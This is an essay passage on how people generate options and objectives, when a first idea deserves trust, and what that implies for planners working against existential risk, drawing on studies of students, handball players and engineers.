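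Psychologists have also studied lists of actions directly. *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* reviews experiments in which college students suggested ways to solve realistic problems. In several studies, the students rarely thought of all the actions worth considering. In one of these, by Pliske, Gettys, Manning and Casey in 1982, substantial payments did not improve the number or quality of the suggestions.

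The message about missing objectives worked and payments didn't. These results seem to conflict, though the tasks were different. Perhaps people who are paid have a reason to continue but still don't know that there is anything left to find. If so, Turchin's prizes may have worked mainly because they went to people who hadn't written the chart and could see what it lacked.

### When to trust a first idea

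There is also evidence against making long lists. In 2003, Johnson and Raab found that experienced handball players' first options tended to be better than the ones they thought of later. If ideas arrive roughly in order of quality, someone who keeps listing them will mostly add worse ones.

Whether this helps or harms the final choice depends on how well the person can judge the options. Suppose a player's first idea is worth 1 on average and each of four later ideas is worth 0, all with a standard deviation of 1. A player who always uses the first idea gets 1 on average. One who compares all five perfectly gets 1.5, because one of the later ideas is sometimes excellent. But if the player's judgement of each idea has an error with a standard deviation of 3, picking the one that looks best, without allowing for the order in which the ideas came, gives only about 0.6, which is worse than always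 using the first idea.

Handball players have good reason to trust the order in which options come to mind. They have faced similar situations thousands of times and seen within seconds whether each pass or shot worked, so the first moves they think of are probably ones that have succeeded before. The same should be true of a nurse who recognises a common emergency or a mechanic who hears a familiar noise. People in these situations also often have little time, so a second option may come too late to use.

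Choosing a business school is different, since most people do it once and never find out how the alternatives would have turned out. The experiments on objectives fit this distinction. The objectives that students thought of later were almost as important as the ones they thought of first, so there was little reason to trust the early ones more.

Work on existential risk resembles handball even less, because its feedback is so weak. A planner's first idea is more likely to reflect recent reading or colleagues' current work than what has succeeded. Some tasks in the field do give quick feedback, however. A lobbyist who has arranged hundreds of meetings with officials can probably trust a first instinct about how to approach the next one, but has no comparable experience of choosing between lobbying and building refuges.

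### From car engines to extinction

Some differences between the experiments and planning against existential risk could make the experiments overstate how many options researchers miss, and others could make them understate it. The participants mostly worked alone, often for a few minutes, while researchers on existential risk have had years and can read each other's lists. At Seagate, pooling 12 people's lists filled most of the gaps in any one person's list.

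How much pooling lists helps depends on how differently people think. If 12 people each have an independent 36% chance of thinking of an intervention, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. If they learned the subject from the same sources and all think of the same things, the chance is 64%. A small field is somewhere in between, so a planner may gain more from a list written by a nurse, an insurer or an army engineer than from another list by a colleague.

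In another respect, the participants had an easier task than people looking for interventions against extinction. They knew what they wanted and could recognise a missing objective as soon as they saw it. Nobody can tell at a glance whether an unfamiliar intervention would work, and some would do harm. Missed objectives were nearly as important as listed ones, but we can't assume the same of missed interventions, because many of them may not be worth pursuing.

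Expertise offers only limited protection against overconfidence. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges did. If each range had independently had a 50% chance, all seven would miss less than 1% of the time. The engineers were overconfident when they had to go beyond their data, as researchers on existential risk usually must.

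The experiments also don't test whether people with incomplete lists make worse decisions, which is what matters most to a planner. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this. Someone who misses half of their objectives could still choose the right school, for instance if the best school is good in most respects. Researchers could test this by giving several teams the same problem, having half of them double their list of options before choosing, and asking outside judges to rate the final plans without knowing which teams had done so. The judges could draw on what happened in real floods to rate plans for preparing a city for a flood, but they would have only their own opinions to rate plans for preventing extinction.
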